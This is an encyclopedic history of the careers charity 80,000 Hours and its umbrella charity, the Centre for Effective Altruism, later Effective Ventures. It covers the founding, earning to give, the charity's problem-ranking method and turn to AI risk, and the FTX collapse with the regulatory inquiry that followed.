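# 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, 2011–2026

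## How 80,000 Hours and the shared charity began, 2009–2013

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers. It publishes guides and a podcast, runs a job board and gives free one-on-one advice. Since 2025 it has focused mostly on careers that deal with advanced AI. William MacAskill and Benjamin Todd started it in 2011, when both were students at Oxford. Until April 2025 it was a project inside a charity and had no legal entity of its own. That charity was first called the Centre for Effective Altruism and later Effective Ventures.

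Effective altruism is a movement and a set of ideas about using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with one's money and time. MacAskill and Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, set up one of its earliest organisations, Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. It launched on 14 November 2009 with 23 members. MacAskill told the University of Oxford in an interview that reaching that number had taken about four years of Ord talking about the idea, plus six months of MacAskill's own recruiting.

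### From High Impact Careers to 80,000 Hours

Giving What We Can dealt with how to do good through donations. MacAskill and Todd wanted to ask the same question about jobs, and they doubted that the standard suggestions (teacher, doctor, charity worker) were the only good ones. They formed a discussion group and gave lectures, according to a profile reproduced in Y Combinator's *80,000 Hours (YC S15) Helps Top Graduates Choose Careers That Matter*. According to 80,000 Hours, the pair presented their early ideas in a lecture in February 2011, after which several listeners decided to change their career plans completely and several asked for an organisation. The result was a part-time volunteer project called High Impact Careers.

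Sources give at least three founding dates for 80,000 Hours, and the dates are mostly compatible. MacAskill (2014), in *The history of the term ‘effective altruism’*, dates a "soft launch" to February 2011, the month of the lecture. The wiki of the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, gives July 2011 without tying it to a particular event. Michelle Hutchinson, an early volunteer at Giving What We Can, likewise recalls in *Why I give* that MacAskill and Todd had set the project up by the summer. On the *Nonprofits* page of his website, MacAskill gives October 2011.

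The group probably became 80,000 Hours in October 2011. MacAskill was still using the old name, High Impact Careers, in an email to the team on 13 October. By 22 November he was using the new name publicly, in *Banking as an ethical career* (2011), a post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's ethics blog that described a community of over 40 people. The old name therefore lasted about nine months at most, slightly less than the "a year or so" given in the forum wiki.

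The new name refers to the number of working hours in a typical career, at 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. On a podcast page, 80,000 Hours credits an academic paper by MacAskill as the inspiration, and the figure appears in the paper's second sentence. The journal did not publish the paper until 2013, so the founders must have been working from an earlier version. The paper also contains the argument that first made the organisation known.

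### Replaceability and the case for earning to give

MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, points out that charity jobs are competitive, so if you turned one down, somebody else would do it, perhaps slightly less well. The good you do by taking the job is therefore only the difference between what you achieve and what that person would have achieved.

His example is Sophie, a graduate with two offers. She can work as a doctor for a charity in the developing world on $50,000 a year, or take a lucrative job averaging $150,000 a year and give away two-thirds of it, leaving her the same $50,000 to live on. Suppose she would save ten lives a week as a charity doctor, and the runner-up for the post would have saved nine. By taking the post, Sophie saves one additional life a week. Somebody would replace her in the lucrative job too, but the typical person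 in that job gives away very little. Nearly all of her $100,000 a year is therefore money that charities would not otherwise have had, and it would pay for two charity workers at $50,000 each.

This is the case for earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the pay. MacAskill added that a donor can pick the best charity in the world, while a job-seeker is limited to the jobs on offer. He also argued that a donor who changes her mind about which cause matters most can redirect her money far more easily than a charity worker can retrain. He guessed that a typical graduate could fund two workers, each at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one she would have joined, and that half the benefit of her own charity work would have happened without her. On these guesses, she would make 40 times the difference by donating (two times ten, divided by a half).

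Replaceability contributes a factor of two to the 40, so without it the answer would still be 20. With the nine-lives-out-of-ten figure from the Sophie example, it would contribute a factor of ten, and the total would be 200. The largest factor is the guess that the donor's chosen charity is ten times better than the graduate's likely employer. A graduate who could get hired by one of the best charities would lose that factor, which reduces 40 to four, and that figure assumes she is no better at the work than the people her money would hire. The argument was therefore always much stronger for some people than for others. A member of the group who signed himself Ben conceded this under MacAskill's blog post, saying that people with especially valuable skills, or who are particularly bad at earning money, may do more good by working for a charity directly.

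Todd raised a different problem in his 2012 thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?* He called the comparison between you and your replacement the "Simple Analysis" and criticised it for stopping too early. The runner-up who takes Sophie's post leaves another post, or never takes one they would otherwise have filled. Someone else then moves into that post, and so on down a chain. To know what Sophie adds, you would have to value every step.

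In November 2011 the group presented a simpler version of this argument to the public under the slogan "Banker vs. Aid Worker", and MacAskill defended the campaign on BBC radio. The interviewer, John Humphrys, objected that by this logic everybody should become a banker, leaving nobody to do charity work. 80,000 Hours' *Today Show* (2011) gives the reply that the advice was for individuals choosing at the margin, that charity jobs had plenty of applicants, and that the campaign was hardly persuasive enough to cause a shortage. Humphrys also wondered whether young people who went into banking with generous intentions would keep them. The group answered that this was why it wanted to be a community, whose members could hold one another to their plans. In 2011 no cohort had been earning long enough to show whether that would work.

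A commenter on MacAskill's blog post made the sharpest objection as a joke. He wrote that he was a professional hit man who earned far more than a banker and gave half to charity, and that somebody else would do the killing if he didn't. He asked whether he could join. MacAskill answered with the doctrine of double effect, which says you may cause harm as an unintended side effect of pursuing a much greater good, but not as a means to it. Any harm a banker does is a side effect, while a hit man is paid to do harm. The commenter was unconvinced, and he had a point, because the post's three arguments for banking didn't rule out the hit man. In the published paper, MacAskill distinguishes "reprehensible" careers, which he refuses to defend, from merely "morally controversial" ones, such as engineering for a petrochemical company, which he thinks a donor can often justify.

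Pete Mills objected from the left. In an *Oxford Left Review* debate, paraphrased in *Debate between 80,000 hours and a socialist*, he argued that a philanthropic banker ends up sharing the interests of capital and has too much at stake to challenge it politically. Todd and his colleague Sebastian Farquhar replied that professional philanthropy was only one of the options they put forward. That was true, but a slogan like "Banker vs. Aid Worker" made it easy to miss. 80,000 Hours later retreated from earning to give, and in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) it wrote that it might have been better not to draw attention to replaceability at all.

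### A legal shell for two projects

Around August 2011, the people running Giving What We Can and the careers project decided to incorporate under a shared umbrella because they wanted to pay staff, and a volunteer group with no legal form can't easily employ anyone. The working title was High Impact Alliance. Hutchinson, whose job was to find out how to register a company and a charity, recalls that they chose a single organisation for both groups for flexibility and efficiency.

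Choosing a name took months. MacAskill lists 17 voters, though he is not certain that the list is complete. They included Ord, Todd, Hutchinson, the philosopher Nick Beckstead, Niel Bowerman, who later became chief executive of 80,000 Hours, and Rob Gledhill, who later became chief executive of the UK charity. On 5 December 2011 they had a shortlist of 15 names, including Rational Altruist Community, Effective Utilitarian Community and Big Visions Network. Centre for Effective Altruism won by a clear margin. MacAskill writes that he and his colleagues meant the Centre to be a legal entity with no public presence, and that he thought the phrase "effective altruism" was too abstract to catch on.

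Companies House's *EFFECTIVE VENTURES FOUNDATION (UK)*, which lists the company under its later name, dates the incorporation to 23 February 2012, a year after the lecture. Until February 2013 the company's registered office was Giving What We Can's address at an Oxford ethics institute. The Charity Commission's *Governance EFFECTIVE VENTURES FOUNDATION* dates the registration as a charity to 20 November 2012. People who were there disagree about the founding year because the vote took place in 2011 and the incorporation and registration in 2012. Giving What We Can writes that the two organisations came together to form the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2011, while Todd told Smith (2017), in *Making the Most of Your 80,000 Hours in the Office*, that they founded it in 2012.

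The Centre for Effective Altruism gave 80,000 Hours a legal home. It held the money, employed the staff and carried the legal duties for projects that had no legal entity of their own, an arrangement that nonprofits call fiscal sponsorship. "Incubation" is a slightly misleading word for this, because an incubator normally picks a young project and supports it with its own money and experience. 80,000 Hours already had a name, members and a national radio appearance before the charity existed. At least at first, the projects also funded the charity. In a review of its early impact, 80,000 Hours wrote that it and Giving What We Can had together built the Centre for Effective Altruism, each covering about half of the budget.

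The same review does use "incubated" in the ordinary sense for newer projects such as The Life You Can Save. 80,000 Hours also incubated a group itself, Effective Animal Activism, which became Animal Charity Evaluators. It founded the group in 2012 for less than £1,500, and by the end of that year the group had more than $30,000 of outside funding.

### Trustees, budgets and operations, 2012–2013

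The charity took on its first paid staff in the summer of 2012. Todd graduated and began working full-time in July as executive director of 80,000 Hours, and Hutchinson took over Giving What We Can from MacAskill. By November, 80,000 Hours had a team of five, including interns.

80,000 Hours conducted its first full-time review in December 2012. Todd wrote a report on the previous six months, with goals and a proposed budget. It went to the three trustees of the Centre for Effective Altruism, Ord, Beckstead and MacAskill, who could approve or refuse the budget. (A trustee is a member of a UK charity's board and is legally responsible for everything the charity does.) It also went to an advisory committee of three supporters from outside the daily work, who could comment on strategy but had no vote on spending. The trustees approved the budget, but they worried that looser membership conditions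 might make the project lose focus, and they found the blog too abstract. The committee members had questions about earning to give and discussed with Todd whether to play it down, but had no strong view either way.

Both projects also relied on one central operations team, but the December review acknowledges problems in coordinating it. The remedy was to define the team's responsibilities and shift more power from the trustees to the executive directors.

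The arrangement didn't hold for long. Around March 2013 the operations team ran out of capacity, which 80,000 Hours' *Our Progress* ranks as the worst mistake of that half-year. Two interns arrived more than a month late because nobody had finished their visa applications in time, and at the peak Todd was spending about half his working time on operations. He blamed thin planning, too few interns, and the fact that the person running operations lacked the authority to make decisions. The trustees had delegated power to the executive directors, who had not passed it further down. Meanwhile the number of people working at the charity had doubled. The next fix was to create an executive director for the Centre for Effective Altruism. Bowerman was to take the post in September 2013 and give about half his time to the central organisation. The legal shell was already starting to need its own staff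 and leadership, and 80,000 Hours lost one of its managers to it.

In a self-evaluation from the same summer, 80,000 Hours reported that it ran a team of about 7.5 full-time workers on less than £100,000 a year and had reserves for only two months. It also reported that in November 2012 it had relied almost entirely on MacAskill for fundraising.

MacAskill both led 80,000 Hours and helped oversee it. Petrie-Flom Center's *Introducing Guest Blogger William MacAskill* (2013) describes him as founder and president of 80,000 Hours and vice-president of Giving What We Can. He also raised money for 80,000 Hours, was one of the three trustees who approved its budget, and sat in on the advisory committee's first meeting. The other two trustees, Ord and Beckstead, had also been involved earlier. Both had voted on the charity's name, and Ord had co-founded Giving What We Can.

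The next review, in the summer of 2013, shows the overlap clearly. 80,000 Hours' *Trustee and Advisory Board Report* names all three trustees but includes a statement from only one, MacAskill. He praised the leadership, which meant Todd, but he wanted well-documented examples of significant career changes that 80,000 Hours had clearly caused in the past six months or year. He also noted that the website still had little concrete advice apart from earning to give. Beckstead had carried out a separate evaluation, and Todd conceded in his summary of it that the evidence on changed careers was patchy and anecdotal. The advisory board raised the same doubt. These were real criticisms, and 80,000 Hours published them, but everyone with power over its budget had helped to build it.

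Working mainly from Beckstead's evaluation, Todd estimated that the 400 members who joined in that half-year would eventually send an extra $4.4 million to top charities, within a range of $0.28 million to $68 million. The top of that range is more than 200 times the bottom, and Todd chose not to base his case on the estimate.

By the end of 2013 there was a fuller answer to MacAskill's complaint. 80,000 Hours' *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* counts 107 "significant plan changes", meaning people who reported a shift of at least 20% in their career intentions and attributed it to 80,000 Hours. It dates 14 to 2011, before the charity existed, 34 to 2012 and 59 to 2013. Of these people, 39 were pursuing earning to give. 80,000 Hours had by then spent £147,000 and used about 13 years of its team's labour. It did the counting itself, and about a quarter of the people knew its staff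 personally. It judged that it had more likely overstated its influence than understated it.

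## Growth inside the charity and the turn to AI risk, 2013–2022

From the count of 107 plan changes, 80,000 Hours concluded that its advice could move people into different careers. Its *Summary of the annual review May 2014* calls the result an "initial proof of concept". But according to its *Review of progress July 2013 to April 2014*, only Todd and two colleagues worked on the project from January 2014, apart from its half share of the charity's central staff. In some months they turned down 90% of the people who asked for coaching. They also applied to Y Combinator, a Californian programme that trains and funds start-ups, and didn't get in.

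Y Combinator accepted 80,000 Hours in 2015. *Plans for the coming year May 2015* describes the previous three years as a "discovery phase" and sets a target for the "growth phase" of raising significant plan changes from about ten a month to fifty by October 2016. The team spent June to September 2015 in the San Francisco Bay Area and decided there to put online articles ahead of coaching, because an article can reach more readers without more staff. In October 2016 it recorded over 200 plan changes, four times the target.

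A target like that encourages easy wins, because a student who changes her degree course counts as much as a lawyer who leaves his firm. To correct this, 80,000 Hours began in October 2015 to rate each change 0.1, 1 or 10 according to its expected impact. Over the next two years, the ratings led the organisation to shift from advising many graduates towards finding a few people for unusual jobs.

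### The retreat from earning to give

Earning to give lost its central place in 2015, when it was still producing some of the best figures. 80,000 Hours' *Summary of our annual review May 2015* (2015) reported that people the organisation had helped intended to give an extra £6.9 million to charity within three years. The organisation had spent only £300,000 since its founding. But in the plans it published with the summary, it rated the potential of people who had gone to build skills or enter research or politics as "equally or even more important" than those donations. The Effective Altruism Forum wiki also dates the change to around 2015.

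The reason was a shortage of people. By December 2016, 80,000 Hours (2016) described its aim as solving "talent gaps rather than funding gaps". A talent gap is a job that a cause can fund but can't find anyone suitable to do. MacAskill had originally valued a donor by the number of charity workers her money could hire, an argument that is much weaker if there is nobody suitable to hire.

Michael Page's career shows the change. He was already doing what 80,000 Hours had recommended in 2011, working as a lawyer on track to become a partner and giving away most of his income. After reading an 80,000 Hours post on talent gaps, he left the law and became one of the most senior people at the Centre for Effective Altruism. He thought there was a 75% chance that, without 80,000 Hours, he would still have been earning to give. 80,000 Hours counted the move among its best results, even though it cost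 charities hundreds of thousands of dollars a year in donations.

Of the 32 plan changes that 80,000 Hours rated 10 in 2015 and 2016, 16 were made by people who had joined effective altruist organisations, five by people earning to give and three by very wealthy donors. Some of the 16 had taken jobs at 80,000 Hours' parent charity, so its measure of success partly counted recruitment for that charity. Only four people earning to give appear in the comparable list for 2017. In the 2013 count, 39 of 107 people were on that path, but that count included smaller changes, so the fall is probably less steep than it looks.

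80,000 Hours never dropped earning to give altogether. In 2016 it credited itself with 115 new Giving What We Can pledges, and thought these alone could plausibly justify its costs. Until late 2022 its website presented the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried as a positive example of earning to give.

### How AI risk reached first place

In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, Todd describes how the choice of problem also shifted from global health to factory farming and then to threats to civilisation. The argument for the last step came from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and it depends on how many people may live in the future. If there is one generation per century and humanity lasts another 100 million years, a million generations are still to come. A nuclear war that killed everyone would then be far worse than one that killed 99%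 of people, because civilisation could recover from the second.

80,000 Hours first wrote about catastrophic pandemics in 2014. In 2015 it published a career review of technical AI safety research, which studies how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, and identified the field as one of the most pressing talent gaps.

In 2016, AI became 80,000 Hours' top-ranked problem. In its review that December, the organisation reported that it had written nine new problem profiles during the year and rated each problem on a new numerical framework. *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, a reference page that cites the 2016 ratings, ranks AI highest of ten problems and health in the developing world lowest, with AI rated over a thousand times more promising. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* gives 2016 as the year the organisation began arguing that AI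 could be catastrophic.

The following year, Robert Wiblin, its head of research, set out the case in *Positively shaping the development of artificial intelligence* (2017). He argued that humans dominate other species because of their intelligence, so machines that surpass it could decide humanity's fate. He thought such machines could do harm without malice. In his example, a company's algorithms, given the goal of reducing cancer, design a popular drug that kills people before they can develop the disease. He thought that fewer than 100 people in the world were working on how to prevent this kind of failure.

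### The ranking method

The framework came from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, and 80,000 Hours developed it further with staff at the Future of Humanity Institute. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* starts from the quantity that somebody choosing a problem wants to know, which is the good that one extra person or dollar would do. That is hard to estimate directly, so the framework splits it into three parts:

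good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The product gives the right answer because the intermediate terms cancel. The first bracket is scale, or how much better the world would be if somebody solved the whole problem. The second is solvability, or the fraction of the problem that would be solved if the effort on it doubled. The third is neglectedness, or how much extra money would increase that effort in percentage terms. An extra $1 million doubles the funding of a field that has $1 million but barely changes that of a field that has $1 billion.

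These three quantities differ so much between problems that 80,000 Hours scores them on logarithmic scales, where two extra points mean ten times as much and one extra point means about three times as much. Adding the scores is equivalent to multiplying the quantities, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

Scale runs from 0 to 16. A score of 14 means cutting the risk of human extinction by one percentage point, which is counted as equal to saving a billion years of healthy life every year. Neglectedness runs from 12, for a problem that gets $100,000 a year or less, down to 0, for one that gets $100 billion. Solvability runs from 0 to 8, and the top score means doubling the effort would solve the whole problem.

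80,000 Hours did not define solvability this way until early 2017. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* explains that the earlier version had scored solvability qualitatively. The revision also stopped counting money that helps with a problem by accident.

Wiblin published AI's scores in his profile. 80,000 Hours' *Global health* has no scores in its current version, but its figures fit the same scoring table:

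| Factor | AI risk (Wiblin's scores) | Global health (worked out from the profile) |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 15: a 1–10% risk of serious catastrophe within 100 years | About 13: damage of 200–500 million healthy years a year |
| Neglectedness | 8: $10 million a year | 0: about $300 billion a year |
| Solvability | 4: doubling the effort removes about 1% of the risk | 6–8: doubling the effort solves 10–100% |
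| Total | 27 | 19–21 |

The profile calls global health "highly tractable" without giving a percentage, so the solvability range is a generous guess. The totals differ by six to eight points, which makes an extra person on AI risk 1,000 to 10,000 times as valuable as one on global health, consistent with the 2016 ratings.

The total of 27 can also be converted into one person's chance of preventing a catastrophe. Suppose 100 people are working on AI safety and the risk is 3%, roughly the middle of Wiblin's range on a logarithmic scale. Doubling the workforce would remove 1% of the risk, or 0.03 percentage points. Each additional person would contribute a hundredth of that, or about one chance in 300,000 of preventing a catastrophe. 80,000 Hours advises against putting weight on absolute figures like this and uses the scores to compare problems.

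AI risk scored higher than global health mainly because so few people were working on it, which gave it an eight-point lead on neglectedness. It led by only about two points on scale, despite the severity of extinction, and trailed by two to four points on solvability.

### How far to trust the scores

The main objection is that the scores look like measurements but rest on judgement. The figure of 1% for AI's solvability did not come from an experiment. If the true figure were a thousand times smaller, AI would lose six points and most or all of its lead. The scale score also mixes two outcomes, because the scoring table is about extinction while Wiblin's estimate was for a "serious catastrophe". If only one such catastrophe in ten destroyed humanity's future, AI would lose two points.

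The scores also depend on how much future people count. Someone who values preventing extinction at a thousandth of what the table assumes would take six points off AI's score too. Sadoff, in *Artificial Intelligence as an Effective Altruism Cause Area*, objected that the ranking puts a hypothetical disaster ahead of present suffering that people know how to relieve. She thought it reinforced the criticism that effective altruism relies too heavily on numbers.

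80,000 Hours concedes much of this. It calls the trade-offs between different kinds of benefit "extremely uncertain" and admits that it hasn't fully explained its own choices. It is reasonably confident in a gap of four points or more, treats three or fewer as a close call, and doesn't believe that any problem is really 10,000 times better to work on than another. It also considers other evidence before recommending a problem, and it invites readers with different values to define scale differently. It argues that the gaps are often so large that even an inaccurate measurement could be a more useful guide than intuition alone.

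That works well against random error, but it doesn't help much if the errors are all in the same direction, and a handful of like-minded people made most of the judgements. In a later forum thread, *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*, a staff member acknowledged having an "outsized influence" on the lists. They had started from the previous lists, which drew on the views of Todd, Wiblin and their colleague Howie Lempel.

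Wiblin's own defence didn't depend on the scores being exact. He compared work on AI safety to fire insurance, which people buy without being sure their house will burn down. For timing, he relied partly on a survey sent to the 100 most-cited living computer scientists. Only 29 replied, and more than half of them thought it more likely than not that machines could do most human jobs by 2050. This was weak evidence for a date, but perhaps enough to justify taking precautions.

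### From a ranking to a recruitment service

80,000 Hours began recruiting for AI safety before it had finished the ranking. It used a form on its website to find about 50 people with relevant technical backgrounds who wanted to enter the field. It wrote them a guide, set up a mailing group and found them an adviser, the machine learning researcher David Krueger. By the end of 2016, one of them had taken a job at a leading company working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all human intellectual work.

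Frances Ding, a Harvard student, had planned to go to medical school. She told 80,000 Hours that it had made her question how much she would add as one of many almost identically trained doctors, and she now hoped to work on AI safety. This was the replaceability argument of 2011, but it now led to research instead of banking.

In 2017 this kind of recruitment became the main activity. The team stopped giving workshops, which had reached over 2,000 people the year before, and went back to one-to-one advice. It had found that readers of specialist articles made better candidates. The AI profile, for example, ended with an offer of help and drew about 3,000 readers a month, one or two of whom turned out to be excellent candidates for advice. In September 2017 the whole site had 162,640 visitors, of whom 225 applied for advice and 41 spoke to the team. These conversations were usually video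 calls of 30 to 60 minutes, after which the team introduced people to researchers and employers. It expected about eight of the 41 to make a top-rated plan change within 18 months.

AI technical safety was the largest focus that year, according to 80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017* (2017). Over 15 graduate students were aiming for careers in it because of 80,000 Hours. Wiblin had written that the field had "a surplus of funding and a shortage of researchers", but researchers take years to train. 80,000 Hours estimated that 40% of the people behind its top-rated changes in 2017 were already having an impact, compared with 72% in 2016.

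The number of top-rated changes grew from 19 to 50, but the organisation abandoned its target of tripling its overall score. It also decided that a rating of 10 was too low for the best cases, and added ratings of 100 and 1,000. One person received a rating of 1,000, about two-fifths of the year's total of roughly 2,400 on the new scale. That may fairly reflect how unevenly impact is spread, but it makes the total depend heavily on one judgement about one person.

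80,000 Hours built its other services around the same idea. Its podcast, running by 2017, featured interviews with people in the priority fields, and its job board listed vacancies. In its December 2017 review, 80,000 Hours also planned more headhunting, which means finding candidates for particular jobs instead of waiting for applicants. By June 2021 it had "deprioritised" headhunting but kept the podcast, website, job board and advising.

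### California and a change of leadership

80,000 Hours (2016) announced that it would move back to the Bay Area that August, for the pool of talent and the contacts it had made through Y Combinator. Its costs slightly more than doubled in 2017, partly because of the move, higher salaries and a larger team. It later left California, and it listed "the move to California and back" among the topics of a conversation about its history that Todd and Wiblin recorded in June 2022.

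Another topic was why Todd had stepped down as chief executive, a job he had held since the beginning. Howie Lempel replaced him. That August, Hilton published *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, the organisation's longest problem profile so far, and named Lempel as the chief executive who had reviewed it. MacAskill had stopped working on 80,000 Hours in September 2015 to teach and to run the rest of the charity, but he was still one of its trustees.

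### Two meanings of "CEA"

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) began as a legal shell. Over the years, people inside it started running conferences, supporting local groups and managing an online forum under the charity's name, so "CEA" came to mean both the whole charity and one project within it. At the start of 2017, for instance, the *EA Newsletter* (2017) reported that the Centre for Effective Altruism had got into Y Combinator's non-profit programme, although 80,000 Hours, which was legally the same organisation, had been through Y Combinator 18 months earlier.

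People moved easily between CEA and 80,000 Hours. Wiblin had been chief executive of CEA before he became 80,000 Hours' head of research, and by the end of 2016 the two most senior people at CEA, apart from the trustees, had both been influenced by 80,000 Hours.

More projects joined the Centre for Effective Altruism, whose *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* for the year to June 2021 describes the work of five: the community-building project known as CEA, 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can, a donation platform called EA Funds, and the Forethought Foundation, which supported academic research. That year the charity had an income of £18.6 million and spent £14.1 million, of which £8.4 million related to grants.

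80,000 Hours benefited a lot from staying in the charity, which handled payroll, visas, accounts and legal compliance, and whose charitable status gave donors tax relief. A separate organisation would have needed its own board and finance staff, and operations had already taken up much of Todd's time in 2013.

In return, 80,000 Hours gave up less control than its legal position suggests. In its 2017 review, it wrote that it operated as an independent organisation "for most intents and purposes". It set its own strategy and targets and ran its own fundraising. The trustees left daily operations to the senior managers and the director of each project, and twice a year the charity checked each project's results against the project's own measures. But the trustees were legally responsible for all of this work, and they reviewed the pay policy that covered Todd.

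80,000 Hours' largest donors probably had as much practical influence as the trustees. The organisation cost about £116,000 to run in 2013. For 2018 it wanted to raise $1.02 million and expected Open Philanthropy to give between a third and a half of that. It held back its review of 2018 for months until it had heard from some of its largest donors, so that other supporters would know the funding position before it asked them for money (80,000 Hours, 2019). By March 2022 Open Philanthropy had given it over $9.8 million, according to the forum wiki.

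In September 2022 the umbrella charity renamed itself the Effective Ventures Foundation, and the community-building project kept the name Centre for Effective Altruism. "Effective Ventures" came to refer to both the UK charity and its American sister charity, which at first was still legally called Centre for Effective Altruism USA. The change clarified which organisation "CEA" meant but left the legal structure the same, with one UK board still responsible for 80,000 Hours and every other project in the charity.

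## The FTX collapse and the separation, 2022–2025

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and a court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. FTX was a donor to Effective Ventures, which had taken that name two months before the bankruptcy. The collapse affected all of the charity's projects, about a dozen including 80,000 Hours, whether or not they had taken FTX's money.

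The reason was fiscal sponsorship. Nobody can sue a project that has no legal entity of its own, so anyone with a claim over a grant to one project has to bring it against the whole charity. The people winding up a bankrupt company can try to recover money it gave away before the collapse, and FTX had given money to both the British and the American charity.

The UK charity kept a separate fund for each project, and donors' restrictions on their gifts can protect some of that money from creditors. But the projects shared one board, and in mid-2022 they had a single in-house lawyer, who had only just started. The charity's general money could also end up covering a project's shortfall. In 2022 some projects spent money that FTX's foundation had promised but not yet paid, so in effect they were spending general money that the charity had never allotted to them. Effective Ventures' *Trustees'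 Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2023* describes another shared loss, which it doesn't link to FTX. The fund for the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for high-school students, ended that year £1.4 million short, and the charity covered the gap from its unrestricted money.

### Bankman-Fried's ties to the charity

MacAskill met Bankman-Fried through 80,000 Hours. In Swell AI's *Transcript for #361 — Sam Bankman-Fried & Effective Altruism*, MacAskill recalls that he was touring college campuses in 2012 to talk about doing good with a career when somebody put him in touch with Bankman-Fried. Bankman-Fried took up earning to give, and he worked briefly for CEA in 2017, before he made his fortune in cryptocurrency.

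80,000 Hours then helped to promote Bankman-Fried. It praised him on its website and released a long podcast interview with him in April 2022. Wiblin, the interviewer, recorded a new introduction on 1 December, three weeks after the bankruptcy, according to 80,000 Hours (2022). In the second edition of its career guide, published in 2023, 80,000 Hours used Bankman-Fried as a cautionary tale about earning to give and wrote more about avoiding harm.

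By 2022 the UK charity's board also had ties to FTX. Beckstead was chief executive of the FTX Foundation, and MacAskill was an unpaid adviser to its grantmaking arm, the Future Fund. Both were still trustees of the charity, as they had been when it approved 80,000 Hours' first budgets.

A reader commenting on MacAskill's *A personal statement on FTX* (2022) quoted a magazine-style profile in which MacAskill persuades the young Bankman-Fried to earn to give. The reader asked what part MacAskill had really played and what he had checked about FTX before advising the Future Fund. The argument for earning to give doesn't excuse fraud, and MacAskill had refused to defend "reprehensible" careers in his 2013 paper, but neither point shows what he checked. The reader later added that the questions were still valid, though the comment's tone had been too hostile.

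MacAskill said little in public for well over a year. In *Personal reflections on FTX*, MacAskill (2024) recalls drafting a blog post soon after the collapse and badly misjudging how long everything would take. He still felt "pretty clueless" about what he and others should have said. Effective Ventures' lawyers had strongly advised against letting him publish. In the first weeks, the two charities required central approval for anything their staff or trustees said publicly about FTX, then relaxed the rule substantially in February 2023. The rule covered every project because a careless remark by one project's employee could have been used in a claim against all of them.

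### Returning the money

On 19 November 2022, the UK charity reported the bankruptcy to the Charity Commission, the regulator for charities in England and Wales. The charity was holding £3.3 million and $300,000 from FTX and related entities. The trustees set this money aside and obtained clearance from the National Crime Agency. Such clearance protects an organisation from committing a money-laundering offence when it handles funds that may come from crime.

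A year later both charities settled with the FTX estate. Zachary Robinson (2023), then the chief executive of the American charity, announced in *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV* that the two had together paid $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The UK charity's share was $4,246,503, or £3,340,021 in its accounts, so the American charity paid about $22.5 million. Most of what the American charity had received was meant for CEA and for Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors.

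The settlement probably cost 80,000 Hours little directly. According to Robinson, the money came either from FTX or from donors who knew and approved of its use, so the projects could assure other donors that their gifts wouldn't go to the estate. In return for the payment, the estate released the UK charity from all claims. The indirect costs were larger. Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX, and the legal fees for that and related work exceeded $750,000.

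Mintz's investigators interviewed dozens of people and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents. They found no evidence that any employee, project leader or trustee had known about the fraud. Effective Ventures has not published the details, citing confidentiality and legal privilege, so outsiders can't check the finding. The finding also covers only whether people knew of a crime, not whether those close to Bankman-Fried should have been more suspicious. Robinson acknowledged that knowledge of a crime wasn't the only concern.

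### The Charity Commission's inquiry

The Commission opened a statutory inquiry into the UK charity on 19 December 2022. When the inquiry became public at the end of January, the Commission said it had no indication of wrongdoing by the trustees but was worried about the charity's assets, according to Civil Society's *Commission probes charity backed by failed crypto platform* (2023). The inquiry lasted 17 months.

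It soon widened, after the trustees filed a second report in February 2023. This one concerned a past safeguarding incident involving a trustee, which had happened before that person joined the board. The trustee resigned. The board investigated and found no wider pattern, but concluded that the charity needed clearer complaints procedures.

The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024), published on 22 May, concludes that the trustees acted "diligently and quickly" after the collapse and complied with their duty to protect the charity's money. It is more critical of the period before the collapse. Until October 2022, new trustees didn't have to disclose possible conflicts of interest, and nobody had formal training in recognising them. Two trustees had roles at FTX's charitable bodies, and it was sometimes unclear which organisation they were acting for. The charity had financial policies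 but didn't follow them or review them regularly as its income grew, and it had no dedicated finance team until 2022. In the year to June 2023, the UK charity took in £62 million, more than three times its income two years earlier.

The Charity Commission found no evidence that these weaknesses had led to an unmanaged conflict over FTX's money, or that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests. Effective Ventures (2024) welcomed the result as a finding of "no wrongdoing". That fairly summarises the trustees' conduct, but the charity had been lucky as well as diligent, because the Commission also found that the lack of a formal process had exposed it to risk. In a Commission press release, Amy Spiller, its head of investigations, said the charity was now "on a surer footing".

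### A year of interim leaders

Before the collapse, neither charity had a chief executive. The head of each project reported directly to the board, according to *Announcing interim CEOs of EVF* (2023), so nobody worked full-time on problems that belonged to the charity as a whole. In November 2022 the UK trustees appointed Howie Lempel, the chief executive of 80,000 Hours, as interim chief executive of the UK charity. 80,000 Hours thus lost its leader to the central organisation, which had already taken one of its managers in 2013.

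Brenton Mayer ran 80,000 Hours as interim chief executive throughout 2023. Lempel was supposed to return, so the organisation didn't look for a permanent replacement until he decided in October 2023 not to come back. It considered internal and outside candidates and appointed Niel Bowerman in January 2024. Rob Gledhill took over from Lempel at the UK charity in December 2023 according to Effective Ventures (2024), or on 1 January 2024 according to its accounts for the previous year.

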